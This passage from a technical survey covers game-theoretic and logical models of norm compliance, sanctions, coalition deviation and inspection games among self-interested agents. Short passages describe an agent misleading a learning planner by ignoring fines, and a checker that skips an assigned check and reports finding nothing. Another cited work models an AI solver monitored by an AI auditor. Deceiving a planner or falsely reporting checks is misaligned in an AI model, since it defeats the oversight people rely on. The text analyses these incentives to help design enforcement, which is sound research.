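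Suppose a norm requires slowing down in heavy rain, and compliance scores −0.6 on self-interest because the driver is late, 0.4 on sanctions and 0.2 on emotions (invented scores). With equal weights, the average is 0 and the agent ignores the norm. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is −0.27, so if θ is 0.2 the agent sets out to break the norm. Raising the sanction score to its maximum of 1 brings the average only to −0.07, so no fine could make this agent want to comply. The deterrence rule does not limit the effect of fines in this way, as long as the detection probability is above zero.

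Ignoring a norm differs from complying with it. An assistant that ignores the rain norm plans the route its driver prefers, probably a fast one. An observer who saw the car speeding couldn't tell which side of −θ the agent was on.

### Planning ahead

These rules cover only the immediate choice, but many sanctions restrict what the agent can do later. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, builds such sanctions into a Markov decision process. The agent first selects the norms it would consider breaking and rules out any action that would break the others. For each norm it might break, it copies its model of the world and edits the copy to represent the world after punishment, when some actions may be unavailable or less likely to succeed. A forbidden action then moves the agent into the edited copy with the detection probability p, and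 leaves it in the original model with probability 1 − p. Standard planning methods find the policy with the highest expected reward, which may include violations.

To see what this adds, suppose the posting site bans an author for good when a check catches a forbidden post. The author posts once a day and values each day's payoff at 90% of the previous day's. Staying honest forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Breaking the norm today and being honest afterwards is worth

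(1 − p)(2 + 0.9 × 10) = 11(1 − p),

which is more than 10 only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Without the ban, the author would violate at any p below 50%.

The same ban deters a less patient author less. If each day counts for half as much as the one before, the threshold is one third. The threshold returns to one half on the author's last day, and it is one half every day for an author who can return at once under another name. A modeller who treats the ban as a fixed fine would miss these differences. The planner accounts for them, but it needs a complete model of its environment and the right value of p, and it represents other agents only as part of that environment. The paper describes the design briefly and reports no experiments.

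*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) penalizes the agent for violating a norm, whether or not anyone detects the violation. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula with a weight. At every step, the agent either keeps a norm or suspends it. Each step of suspension adds the norm's weight to the agent's total penalty, with later steps discounted by a factor of 0.99. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

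The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), avoid damage to itself (200), don't let humans get hurt (40,000) and don't interrupt people who are talking (5). In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot takes three steps to evaporate. Waiting has a discounted penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and vacuuming has a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor and a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

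In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. If it warns them and then leaves the glass there forever, its discounted violations total 103.96, with 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the likely interruption and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for the dirty floor. That is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up. This result depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.999, the dirty floor alone would add 1,000, and the robot would do better to vacuum the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable.

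The robot breaks norms because it can't satisfy them all, and it gains nothing by doing so. The model has no reward function, and although Kasenberg and Scheutz allow for adding one, norms would still take priority. As with Alcaraz's remedies for norm avoidance, no reward could then lead the agent to break a norm. Modelling self-interested deviation would require putting rewards and norm weights on the same scale, so that the agent suspends a norm when a step of violation yields more reward than the norm's weight. The weight would then serve as the fixed cost k. Planning time also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

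### Weighing reasons in pairs

Slavkovik and colleagues do without a single scale altogether. Their agent compares its options two at a time, and each reason has two weights in a comparison: how strongly it supports option a over option b, and how strongly it counts against choosing b over a. Write J(a, b) and R(a, b) for the two totals. Then

- a is acceptable against b if J(a, b) ≥ R(b, a);
- a is decisive against b if R(a, b) > J(b, a).

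The worked example is an activist who posts banned images as a protest. When protest is compared with obedience, the reasons for protest are public health, the prospect of reform and the value of taking an open stand, which together have a J of 8 and an R of 5. The reasons for obedience are avoiding a ban and preserving general respect for rules, with a J of 4 and an R of 3. Protest is acceptable because its J is at least as high as obedience's R (8 ≥ 3), and decisive because its R is higher than obedience's J (5 > 4). Protest also passes both tests against posting the images quietly, by 6 to 4 on the first and 4 to 3 on the second.

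The sanction affects this choice in steps. Suppose a longer ban adds 1 to the support for obeying. Obedience then has a J of 5, equal to the R of 5 against it, so both obeying and protesting are acceptable in that comparison. A third weight, for how commendable each acceptable option is, would have to decide between them. Protest would become unacceptable only if the total against it rose from 3 to above 8.

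The deterrence rule is the special case in which the only reasons are the gain g and the expected sanction ps, each with equal weights for and against. Violating is then decisive exactly when g > ps. But the same reason can have different weights in different comparisons. In the example, the support for avoiding a sanction is 2 when protesting is compared with obeying, but 1 when protesting is compared with posting quietly. The example uses 18 weights to produce one decision, so the model is a reasonable way to document an agent's thinking but a poor way to predict it, unless something other than the choice itself fixes the weights.

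### Whether norm sensitivity explains too much

Norm-sensitive utility has only two free quantities, γ and c*, but critics can object that these are enough to explain any contribution. If an agent contributes 14 tokens, we can say that the norm is 20 and γ is 0.05. If it contributes 8, we can keep the same norm and say that γ is 0.025. Fehr and Schurtenberger themselves warn that a theory that can postulate a norm for any behaviour is "irrefutable and thus empty".

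Researchers can measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. One method is to let bystanders pay to punish players in a game where each player either cooperates or defects. When one player defected and the other cooperated, 45.8% of bystanders punished the defector. When both defected, 20.8% punished, and when both cooperated, 4.2% did. The bystanders evidently thought defection was much worse when the other player had cooperated, as a conditional norm implies. Another method is to ask each group member what the others should contribute.

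A third method, by Krupka and Weber, pays people to guess how most others would rate the appropriateness of an action. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used it in two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, participants rated 11 ways of splitting £10 with a stranger. They rated the splits less appropriate when a language model had chosen them on someone's behalf than when a person had, although the most common response was the same in both cases. A norm measured for people may therefore not apply exactly to software that acts for them.

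These measurements also show that the formula's single number c* can't represent both which contribution people consider most appropriate and how much they tolerate a lower one. In one study of contribution games that Fehr and Schurtenberger discuss, people rated full contribution as most appropriate whatever the others gave, but they were much more tolerant of a low contribution when the others had given little.

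The objection has less force for artificial agents, because the designer usually writes the norm. If the instructions say to contribute 20 tokens, c* is 20 and only γ is free. Even when both are unknown, the model makes predictions that could fail. A contribution of 14 fits c* = 20 with γ = 0.05, but it also fits c* = 17 with γ = 0.1. An expected fine of 0.3 per token separates the two, since the first agent would then give 17 and the second 15.5. Those two observations fix both parameters, and the model has to predict the third. If the agent gives 14 without a fine and 17 with a fine of 0.3, it should give 15.5 with a fine of 0.15. An agent that gave 19 would refute the model, at least if γ is supposed to stay constant. (How to estimate the parameters from noisy behaviour is the subject of a later section.)

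The objection still applies to that last condition. If a modeller may say after the fact that the fine changed γ, no result can count against the model. A later section describes evidence that small fines can lower compliance, and norm-sensitive utility can account for this only if the fine reduces γ or c*. A modeller who assumes such a reduction should specify in advance when it will occur.

### Telling the rules apart

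The table shows what each rule predicts when only one thing changes. "Watched" means that a witness is present who can't report or punish the agent, and "reworded" means that the norm's text changes but its content and the payoffs do not.

| Rule | Larger fine | Watched | Reworded | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Complies once ps exceeds g | No effect | No effect | Violates once g exceeds ps |
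| Norm-sensitive utility | Shortfall shrinks gradually | Effect if γ reflects fear of disapproval | Effect if it changes γ or beliefs about others | Shortfall grows gradually |
| BOID priority order | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Weighted willingness (Criado and colleagues) | More willing to comply, up to a ceiling | Possible, through emotions | Possible, through the norm's perceived importance | Less willing to comply |
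| Self-interested planner (Fagundes and colleagues) | As deterrence, but counts future losses | No effect | No effect | As deterrence |
| Violation-cost planner (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Paired reasons (Slavkovik and colleagues) | Changes in steps | Possible, if it counts as a reason | Possible, if it adds a reason | Changes in steps |

The witness must be powerless because an ordinary witness also raises the probability of detection, which should make even a purely self-interested agent behave better. This is hard to arrange for a language-model agent, which may take the mention of an observer in its prompt as a sign that punishment could follow. It helps to state the detection probability and keep it the same with and without the witness.

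Wording affects how people behave. Fehr and Schurtenberger describe an experiment in which drivers found handbills on their windscreens in a car park. Among drivers whose handbill carried a request not to litter, 10% threw it on the ground, compared with 18% for a request to turn off unnecessary lights and 25% for an invitation to visit an art museum. None of the handbills changed the penalty for littering, so the deterrence rule can't explain the difference unless the request not to litter made drivers think someone was watching.

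But an effect of wording doesn't by itself show that the agent's norm sensitivity, γ, has changed. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Stock Market Game" when both players move at once, but the name makes no difference when one player moves first and the other sees the move. Fehr and Schurtenberger infer that the name changes what players expect of each other, since a second mover doesn't have to guess what the other will do. The same test would work on artificial agents. If rewording a norm changes an agent's behaviour only when it can't see what the others have done, the wording has probably changed its expectations and not γ.

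## Checking whether compliance is an equilibrium

The decision rules so far take other agents' behaviour as given. But each agent's best choice may depend on whether the others comply. The usual test of a norm is therefore whether universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by breaking the norm alone.

### Normative system games

Ågotnes and colleagues turn this test into a calculation. In their example, two agents share a resource, and the norm makes them take turns by forbidding both "keep" arrows. Before the system starts, each agent permanently chooses to comply or defect, and the model deletes only the compliant agents' forbidden arrows.

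Each agent judges the resulting graph by a ranked list of goals. The goals are formulas of computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can express that something happens on every path through the graph or on at least one. An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that the graph guarantees from every starting state. In the example the goals run from 0 to 8, and these are the ones that matter most:

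- Goal 4: it always remains possible that the agent will get the resource later.
- Goal 6: the agent is certain to get the resource again and again.
- Goal 7: as goal 6, and there is always a possible future in which the agent keeps the resource for good.
- Goal 8: the agent always has the resource.

Without the norm, both agents are at 4. If both take turns, they reach 6, a gain of 2 each. If only agent 1 complies, it must hand the resource over while agent 2 may keep it, so agent 2 reaches 7 (a gain of 3) and agent 1 stays at 4 (a gain of 0). The payoffs are these gains, with agent 1's first:

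| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents gain from the norm, but each does better by defecting while the other complies, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium. The other three outcomes are equilibria, because an agent whose partner defects gets 0 whatever it does. In the terms of Leibo and colleagues, this table has greed (against a complier, defecting yields 3 and complying yields 2) but no fear (against a defector, both yield 0), so reassuring each agent that the other will comply would not help.

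(The 3 depends on reading "always" as "from the next step on". The paper's own definition of the operator includes the present, and on that reading agent 2 misses goal 7 when agent 1 starts with the resource. Defecting would then earn 2, the same as complying, and turn-taking would pass the test.)

These utilities are ordinal, so they rank outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. A ranking is enough to find the equilibria, but not to calculate what fine would deter defection, because the difference between 2 and 3 has no size to compare with the probability of detection times the fine. Adding the two agents' payoffs together doesn't make sense either. Ågotnes and colleagues note that a modeller can attach real numbers to the goals instead, and that their results still hold.

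A less obvious limitation is that an agent's utility counts only what the graph guarantees no matter what anyone does, including the agent itself. If nobody complies and agent 1 starts with the resource, it could keep the resource forever. This option doesn't add to agent 1's utility, because the graph also contains a path on which agent 1 gives the resource away. Models in which agents choose strategies, discussed below, don't have this problem.

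### How hard the check is

To check whether compliance with a norm is an equilibrium, we compare each agent's utility when everyone complies with its utility when it alone defects. For 30 agents, this means examining 31 graphs, one for full compliance and one for each lone defector, rather than all of the more than one billion combinations of compliance and defection. The test takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

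Deciding whether some norm passes the test is NP-complete, even with two agents. The problem is in NP because we can check a proposed norm in polynomial time. It is NP-complete because we can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Trying every norm is impractical for a large system, since m arrows have 2^m subsets, but a cleverer search may be much faster.

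The resource example is small enough to try them all. Eight non-empty norms leave each state with a way out, and the paper lists the agents' utilities under each. Applying the test to those utilities gives the following:

| What the norm forbids | Gains of agents 1 and 2 | Is universal compliance an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 keeping | 0, 3 | yes |
| 2 keeping | 3, 0 | yes |
| 1 keeping and 2 keeping (turn-taking) | 2, 2 | **no** |
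| 1 handing over | 1, −4 | yes |
| 2 handing over | −4, 1 | yes |
| 1 keeping and 2 handing over | −4, 4 | yes |
| 2 keeping and 1 handing over | 4, −4 | yes |
| 1 handing over and 2 handing over | −4, −4 | yes |

Turn-taking is the only norm that benefits both agents, but it is also the only one that fails the equilibrium test. The norm in the last row passes because neither agent can gain by defecting alone, even though both are worse off than they would be with no norm. The paper describes passing as a positive incentive to comply, but the formal test requires only that nobody gains by defecting, which is true even of an agent that is indifferent between complying and defecting. A designer therefore needs to check more than whether a norm is stable.

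Larger models make both questions harder. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) surveys related design problems and finds complexities ranging from NP-complete to beyond EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

Checking takes less time in systems where only the number of agents taking each action matters. *Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) illustrates this with a jazz trio whose members can each stay idle or play the piano, the bass or the drums. The concert starts if all three instruments are being played, no matter who plays what. The trio has 64 combinations of actions, but only 20 if we ignore who does what. The time to check such a system grows only polynomially with the number of agents if the numbers of states and actions are fixed. The norms can also depend on what others do ("don't play an instrument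 that someone else is playing"), which a plain list of forbidden actions can't express. The posting site with n agents is such a system, because the damage depends on how many posts are bad and not on who wrote them.

### When some agents defect anyway

Some agents will break even a stable norm, because of a lost message, a virus or a preference that the designer did not foresee. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) therefore examines how much defection can occur before a norm stops achieving its objective.

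One example is a conference computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The norm requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The objective is for each agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs at once.

If either a or b defects, it can hold the printer forever and the other will never be satisfied. The coalition {a, b} is therefore *necessary*, meaning that the norm can't achieve its objective unless both comply. Their compliance isn't enough, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave none for b. If either c or d complies as well, one scanner keeps circulating. The coalitions {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are therefore *sufficient*, meaning that the norm works if they comply, whatever the others do.

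A designer may prefer to know how many agents must comply. In the computer room at least three must, but not every group of three is enough, so success is guaranteed only if all four comply. The paper defines a norm's resilience as the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whoever they are, which is 0 here. If agent a goes home, any two of the remaining three agents are enough, and the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents are there but each needs only a PC, any two are enough, and the resilience is 2.

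A single number hides the fact that the system can do without d but not without a. The most general method is to write the condition for success as a formula, which for the computer room is

a ∧ b ∧ (c ∨ d).

Agents a and b must comply, and so must at least one of c and d. A designer who can watch only three agents should watch a, b and either c or d.

More compliance can make the designer's objective fail. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, the designer wants it to remain possible that b never gets the printer. This objective holds if only b complies, because a can then block the printer, but it fails if a, b and c all comply. To show that a coalition is sufficient, one must therefore, in general, consider every larger coalition too. This makes the problem co-NP-complete, since a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find. If the objective concerns what happens on every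 path, extra compliance can do no harm, so a single check is enough. Finding a norm for which a given set of reliable agents is sufficient is harder, because one must search both for a norm and for coalitions that would defeat it.

These measures work best for accidental defection, where failures are few and unrelated. Self-interested agents in the same position have the same reason to defect, so a resilience of 1 offers little assurance against them. In the computer room, either c or d can keep a scanner permanently without harming the objective, and if both do, only b suffers.

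Robustness also matters to an agent that is deciding whether to obey. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. The first norm forbids the trains from entering together, and the second forbids train 2 from waiting if train 1 has not yet gone through. If train 1 can count on train 2 to obey the second norm, it can wait and both will get through safely. Train 2 has no such assurance, because it must go to obey the second norm and will crash if train 1 goes too. The two trains will then have broken the first norm, which train 2 could have prevented only by breaking the second.

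### Deviation by groups

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone, but several agents may still gain by deviating together. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example. Each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Suppose the norm is to choose 0. A player who breaks it alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0, so universal compliance is an equilibrium, but any two players can double their payoffs by breaking it together. On the posting site, two authors who check and approve each other's forbidden posts would be in a similar position.

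Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define a stronger test. Let σ be the strategies that the agents are supposed to follow. Then σ is *k-resilient* if, for every coalition C of at most k agents, every alternative plan τ for that coalition, and every member i of C,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ for C, σ for everyone else).

A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. In Halpern's example, choosing 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. (This k counts agents that may conspire, whereas the resilience of a norm in the computer room counts agents that may defect for any reason.)

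σ fails the definition if even one member of the coalition gains, even if the others lose. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also considers a weaker form, in which a deviation counts only if every member gains. Suppose that breaking a norm together would raise one agent's payoff by 3 and lower its partner's by 1. The norm passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. Abraham and colleagues prefer the stronger test because one agent may control the others, as when someone hijacks several computers on a network, or may pay them to go along. Here, a payment of 2 would leave both agents better off by 1. The same concern applies to an open system where one owner can enter several agents under different names.

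Resilience ensures that no coalition gains by deviating, but complying agents may still need protection from agents that deviate without gaining. Abraham and colleagues call a set of strategies *t-immune* if no complying agent ends up worse off, whatever up to t others do. Halpern gives the example of agents at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2, but if anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't even 1-immune, since one agent that leaves out of confusion or spite reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

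Immunity is a strict requirement for a norm, because most norms exist to prevent harm to others. On the shared posting site, one forbidden post lowers the other agent's payoff by 0.8, so honest posting is not 1-immune. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) uses a weaker version that allows the complying agents to lose up to r. With r = 0.8, honest posting on the two-agent site would meet this weaker requirement.

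Strategies that are both k-resilient and t-immune often don't exist. They are easier to find with a mediator, a trusted party that receives messages from all the agents and tells each one what to do. Halpern summarises results showing that more than 3k + 3t agents can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, without knowing each other's preferences. Under this condition, tolerating one agent that deviates for its own gain and one that behaves erratically requires at least seven agents. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, three agents can get arbitrarily close to the mediator's results.

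### Choosing norms and sanctions together

When a useful norm isn't an equilibrium, a designer can add sanctions until it is. Suppose the payoffs in the turn-taking game are real amounts, and defecting carries an expected sanction of x. If x is more than 1, complying is better whatever the other agent does, so universal compliance is the only equilibrium. If x is between 0 and 1, an agent facing a defector prefers to comply, since complying yields 0 and defecting yields −x. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium. But an agent facing a complier still prefers to defect, since 3 − x is more than 2. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one agent complies and the other exploits it. A small sanction would therefore reduce the number of defectors from two to one, and the remaining defector could keep the resource permanently.

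*Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) generalises this approach. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a desired result. Here the rules are the norms and sanctions, and the game is a concurrent game, in which all agents act at once in each state and their joint action determines the next state.

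An earlier conference paper by Bulling and Dastani, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, sets out the main definitions. Norms are rules that label states. For example, a state where a car is parked without payment is labelled a parking violation. A sanction rule then changes the facts of the state, for instance by adding a €50 fine. Each agent has an ordered list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a utility, and receives the utility of the first formula that the course of events satisfies. The fine affects an agent only if the agent's formulas mention fines or something that depends on them.

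The designer lists the combinations of preferences the agents might have and specifies which courses of events are acceptable for each. A set of norms and sanctions *implements* this specification if, for every combination on the list, every Nash equilibrium leads to an acceptable course of events. If taking turns is the only acceptable behaviour in the turn-taking game, an expected sanction of 1.5 would implement the specification and one of 0.5 would not.

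In the paper's worked example, two agents each show heads or tails. If their choices differ, two facts, m₁ and m₂, both become true. In one combination of preferences, agent 1 wants both facts to be true, agent 2 wants m₂ to be true, and the designer wants the two facts never to be true together. Without norms, the equilibria are the two mismatches, which give each agent a payoff of 1 but produce the outcome the designer wants to avoid. The norm counts m₁ and m₂ being true together as a violation, and the sanction makes m₁ false. The equilibria are then the two matches, which satisfy the designer and give each agent a payoff of 0.

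In the paper's calculation, however, the sanction makes the mismatched moves unavailable, and agents that attempt them get −1. The example therefore shows regimentation more than deterrence. The framework can represent a real fine, as in the parking rule, but it applies every sanction automatically and at no cost. The next section discusses the further problems that arise from paying agents to detect violations and impose sanctions.

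A set of norms also meets the definition if the game has no equilibrium, because the definition only applies a condition to every equilibrium that exists. A game can lack an equilibrium in this model because agents don't randomise. A designer should separately check that there is at least one.

Checking whether given norms and sanctions implement a specification is harder than the test for normative system games. To show that they fail, one must find an equilibrium with an unacceptable result, which includes ruling out every profitable deviation from it. The problem therefore contains a search within a search, and it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where NP and co-NP make up the first. Deciding whether any suitable norms and sanctions exist adds another search and moves the problem to the third level.

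### Recent work on designing equilibria

Later papers study similar questions about taxes and subsidies, often without using the word "norm". *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) looks for subsidies that produce a desired equilibrium. It also reports that with richer goals, expressed in linear temporal logic, deciding whether some equilibrium has a given property is complete for doubly exponential time, far harder than checking the same property without strategic reasoning.

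*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland and Gutierrez, 2023) studies taxes on agents that put achieving their goal ahead of any cost. A tax can influence how such an agent pursues its goal but can't make it give the goal up. If an author's goal is to get a forbidden picture published, no tax will deter it as long as publication is possible. This result depends on an assumption about how the agent weighs its motives, as it does for the agents that rank their motives instead of adding them up. The deterrence rule assumes the opposite, that a large enough cost can outweigh the goal.

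The paper also distinguishes static taxes, which are the same whenever agents take the same actions in the same state, from dynamic taxes, which can also depend on what happened earlier. A dynamic tax could, for example, start penalising an agent for keeping the shared resource after three turns. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024) applies the same idea using reward machines, which are small automata that track events and pay rewards accordingly. It evaluates the result by the system's average performance over time rather than by whether a formula is true, so a designer can aim to reduce congestion as well as to eliminate it.

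*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) studies whether a game has an equilibrium that reaches a given level of total welfare, or one that no other outcome improves on for everybody. The second requirement would exclude the norm in the resource example that left both agents worse off. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies games that involve chance. It shows that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, even when the game lasts a bounded number of steps. Any model with a detection probability involves chance, so modellers who combine random monitoring with rich goals may face the same difficulty.

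*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) instead trains a neural network to choose the incentives. This requires the set of equilibria to be convex, and the set of Nash equilibria often isn't. For example, the turn-taking game with a small fine has one equilibrium in which agent 1 exploits agent 2 and another in which the roles are reversed, but if each agent independently tosses a coin to choose its role, the result is generally not an equilibrium. The paper therefore uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the agents' choices. A platform could provide this signal by announcing whose turn it is. Without such a signal, separate agents may be unable to reach the equilibrium that the designer computed.

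### The cost of assuming rationality and known preferences

All these models assume that agents choose their best responses and that the designer knows, at least roughly, what the agents want. An example from *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) shows why it is reasonable to accept some of this. If the designer of a self-driving car makes no assumptions about other drivers, they might all conspire to kill the passenger, so the safest policy is to leave the car in the garage. If the designer assumes that other drivers pursue their own goals, the car can leave the garage, but its safety then depends on whether the designer is right about those goals.

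*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) criticises Bulling and Dastani's framework for treating each agent's preferences as public. In its alternative, agents have private information, and the designer needs to know only the probabilities of the different possibilities. This assumption is weaker but still strong for an open system, where the designer may know little about which agents will join.

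A planner can also try to learn what agents want by watching them. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner doesn't know the agents' preferences, and it sets new incentives each season using observations from earlier seasons. It aims to shrink two averages towards zero: the shortfall from the social optimum, and the gap between what the planner pays out and takes in. In general, this kind of learning gives a far-sighted agent a reason to mislead. If an agent expects its current behaviour to determine future fines, it may ignore a fine that would otherwise deter it, hoping the planner will conclude that fines don't work.

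Agents can also have preferences that the designer didn't think to include in the model. Both Halpern and Abraham et al. cite the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing uses bandwidth, risks a lawsuit, and brings the sharer nothing. An equilibrium model would predict that nobody shares. Almost 70% of users did share nothing, but the top 1% of sharers supplied nearly half of all responses, so the network depended on users whose behavior the model would have failed to predict. Similarly, nearly all agents could comply with a norm as predicted while a few with unusual aims do most of the damage.

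The assumption of full rationality also ignores the effort of working out what to do. Halpern describes a game in which you receive a large number and may guess whether it is prime. A correct guess wins $10, a wrong one loses $10, and saying nothing earns $1. The only equilibrium is to give the right answer. But if working out the answer costs more than $9, saying nothing is better. Similarly, an agent may follow a norm because looking for a profitable violation would take more effort than the gain is worth.

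Abraham and colleagues use a version of equilibrium that can reflect this. Strategies form an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, so a modeller can set ε to the effort of finding and planning a violation, measured in units of payoff. In the turn-taking game with numerical payoffs, the gain from defecting alone is 1, so universal compliance is an ε-equilibrium if ε is at least 1. Keeping a resource takes no ingenuity, so a realistic ε for this game is close to zero. For a norm whose loopholes are hard to find, ε might be large at first, but it will fall as agents become better at searching or begin to share what they find. A norm that was stable when the designer checked it can then become unstable without any change to the rule or the sanction.

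## Modelling monitoring and punishment by self-interested agents

The calculations so far assume that the designer sets the detection probability. In many systems, though, the agents do the checking themselves, and an agent that earns more by skipping a check will skip it. A model of enforcement must therefore include the checker's choice as well as the violator's.

### The inspection game

The inspection game is the standard model of these two choices. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another agent is meeting legal obligations it has an incentive to violate. Researchers have applied the game to arms control, tax audits and fare-dodging.

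*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses a simple version of the inspection game. In the same notation as the deterrence rule, the agent gains g from a violation and loses s if the inspector checks. A check costs the inspector c, and finding a violation earns it a reward r. The sanction is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost. The table gives the agent's payoff first.

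| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | g − s, r − c | g, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the agent always complies, the inspector saves c by not checking, but if the inspector never checks, the agent violates. If the agent always violates, the inspector checks, and then the agent does better to comply. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. If the agent violates with probability x and the inspector checks with probability y, then xr = c and ys = g, which gives

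x = c/r and y = g/s.

On the posting site, g is 1 and s is 2, so the inspector checks half the time. If a check costs the inspector 0.1 and finding a violation earns it 1 (invented figures), authors violate the norm 10% of the time. Doubling the sanction to 4 halves the checking rate to 25%, but the violation rate stays at 10%. Doubling the inspector's reward would halve the violation rate to 5%.

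The deterrence rule assumes a fixed probability of detection, so it implies that a large enough sanction stops violations. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit Tsebelis with naming this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe Fallacy", which means treating a game against a responsive opponent as a decision made alone.

Experiments with people support only half of the prediction. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it in the laboratory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that they found heavier punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to people's limited strategic reasoning. Someone who notices the larger fine but doesn't foresee the drop in inspection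 will be deterred.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies the same game to a pair of AI systems, a solver that does a task and an auditor that may check its work. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the rate of auditing, and the auditor's payoffs alone determine how often the solver behaves as intended. If AI systems are like people, this result should hold better for solvers that anticipate the auditor's response than for solvers that react only to the size of the penalty.

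In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, agents and inspectors imitate their peers instead of reasoning strategically. Agents and inspectors form separate populations. At each step, one member of each population compares its latest payoff with that of a random peer, and the larger the peer's advantage, the more likely the member is to copy the peer. In very large populations, the violation and inspection rates cycle. When violations are rare, inspectors stop checking, so violations increase until checking again gives inspectors a higher payoff than not checking.

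In small populations, chance eventually pushes this cycle to the point where everyone in a population does the same thing. Heavy penalties make violators more likely to die out, so the size of the penalty does matter. Penalties barely larger than the gain from a violation also suppress violations, and violators are most likely to take over when penalties are moderate.

When there are very few inspectors relative to agents, the penalty no longer affects the outcome, which depends instead on the initial violation rate. If that rate is below c/r, checking is unprofitable, so the inspectors soon stop and every agent ends up violating the norm. If it is above c/r, violators die out. A low initial violation rate can therefore lead to a worse outcome than a high one. But these results assume that agents only copy one another, so a strategy nobody uses can never return. An inspector that occasionally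 checked a post as an experiment would discover that checking had become profitable again.

Inspectors can also do better by committing in advance. Suppose a checker has one check to use over two days, and an author who can see whether the check has been used plans at most one violation. The author gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. Under von Stengel's formula, the checker uses the check on day one with probability 1/3. If the two sides' interests are directly opposed and they choose simultaneously, the author violates on day one with probability 1/3. Otherwise it waits, and violates on day two if the check has been used. The chance of a violation is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

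If the checker instead commits to this schedule, the author is willing to wait on day one, and a slightly higher chance of a first-day check would make waiting strictly better than violating that day. The author then violates on day two only if the checker has already used the check, so the chance of a violation falls to about 1/3. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership".

A platform can commit to a schedule by writing it into its software. Holding other agents to a schedule is harder, because an agent can agree to check a post, skip the check, and report that it found nothing.

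### Paying agents to check

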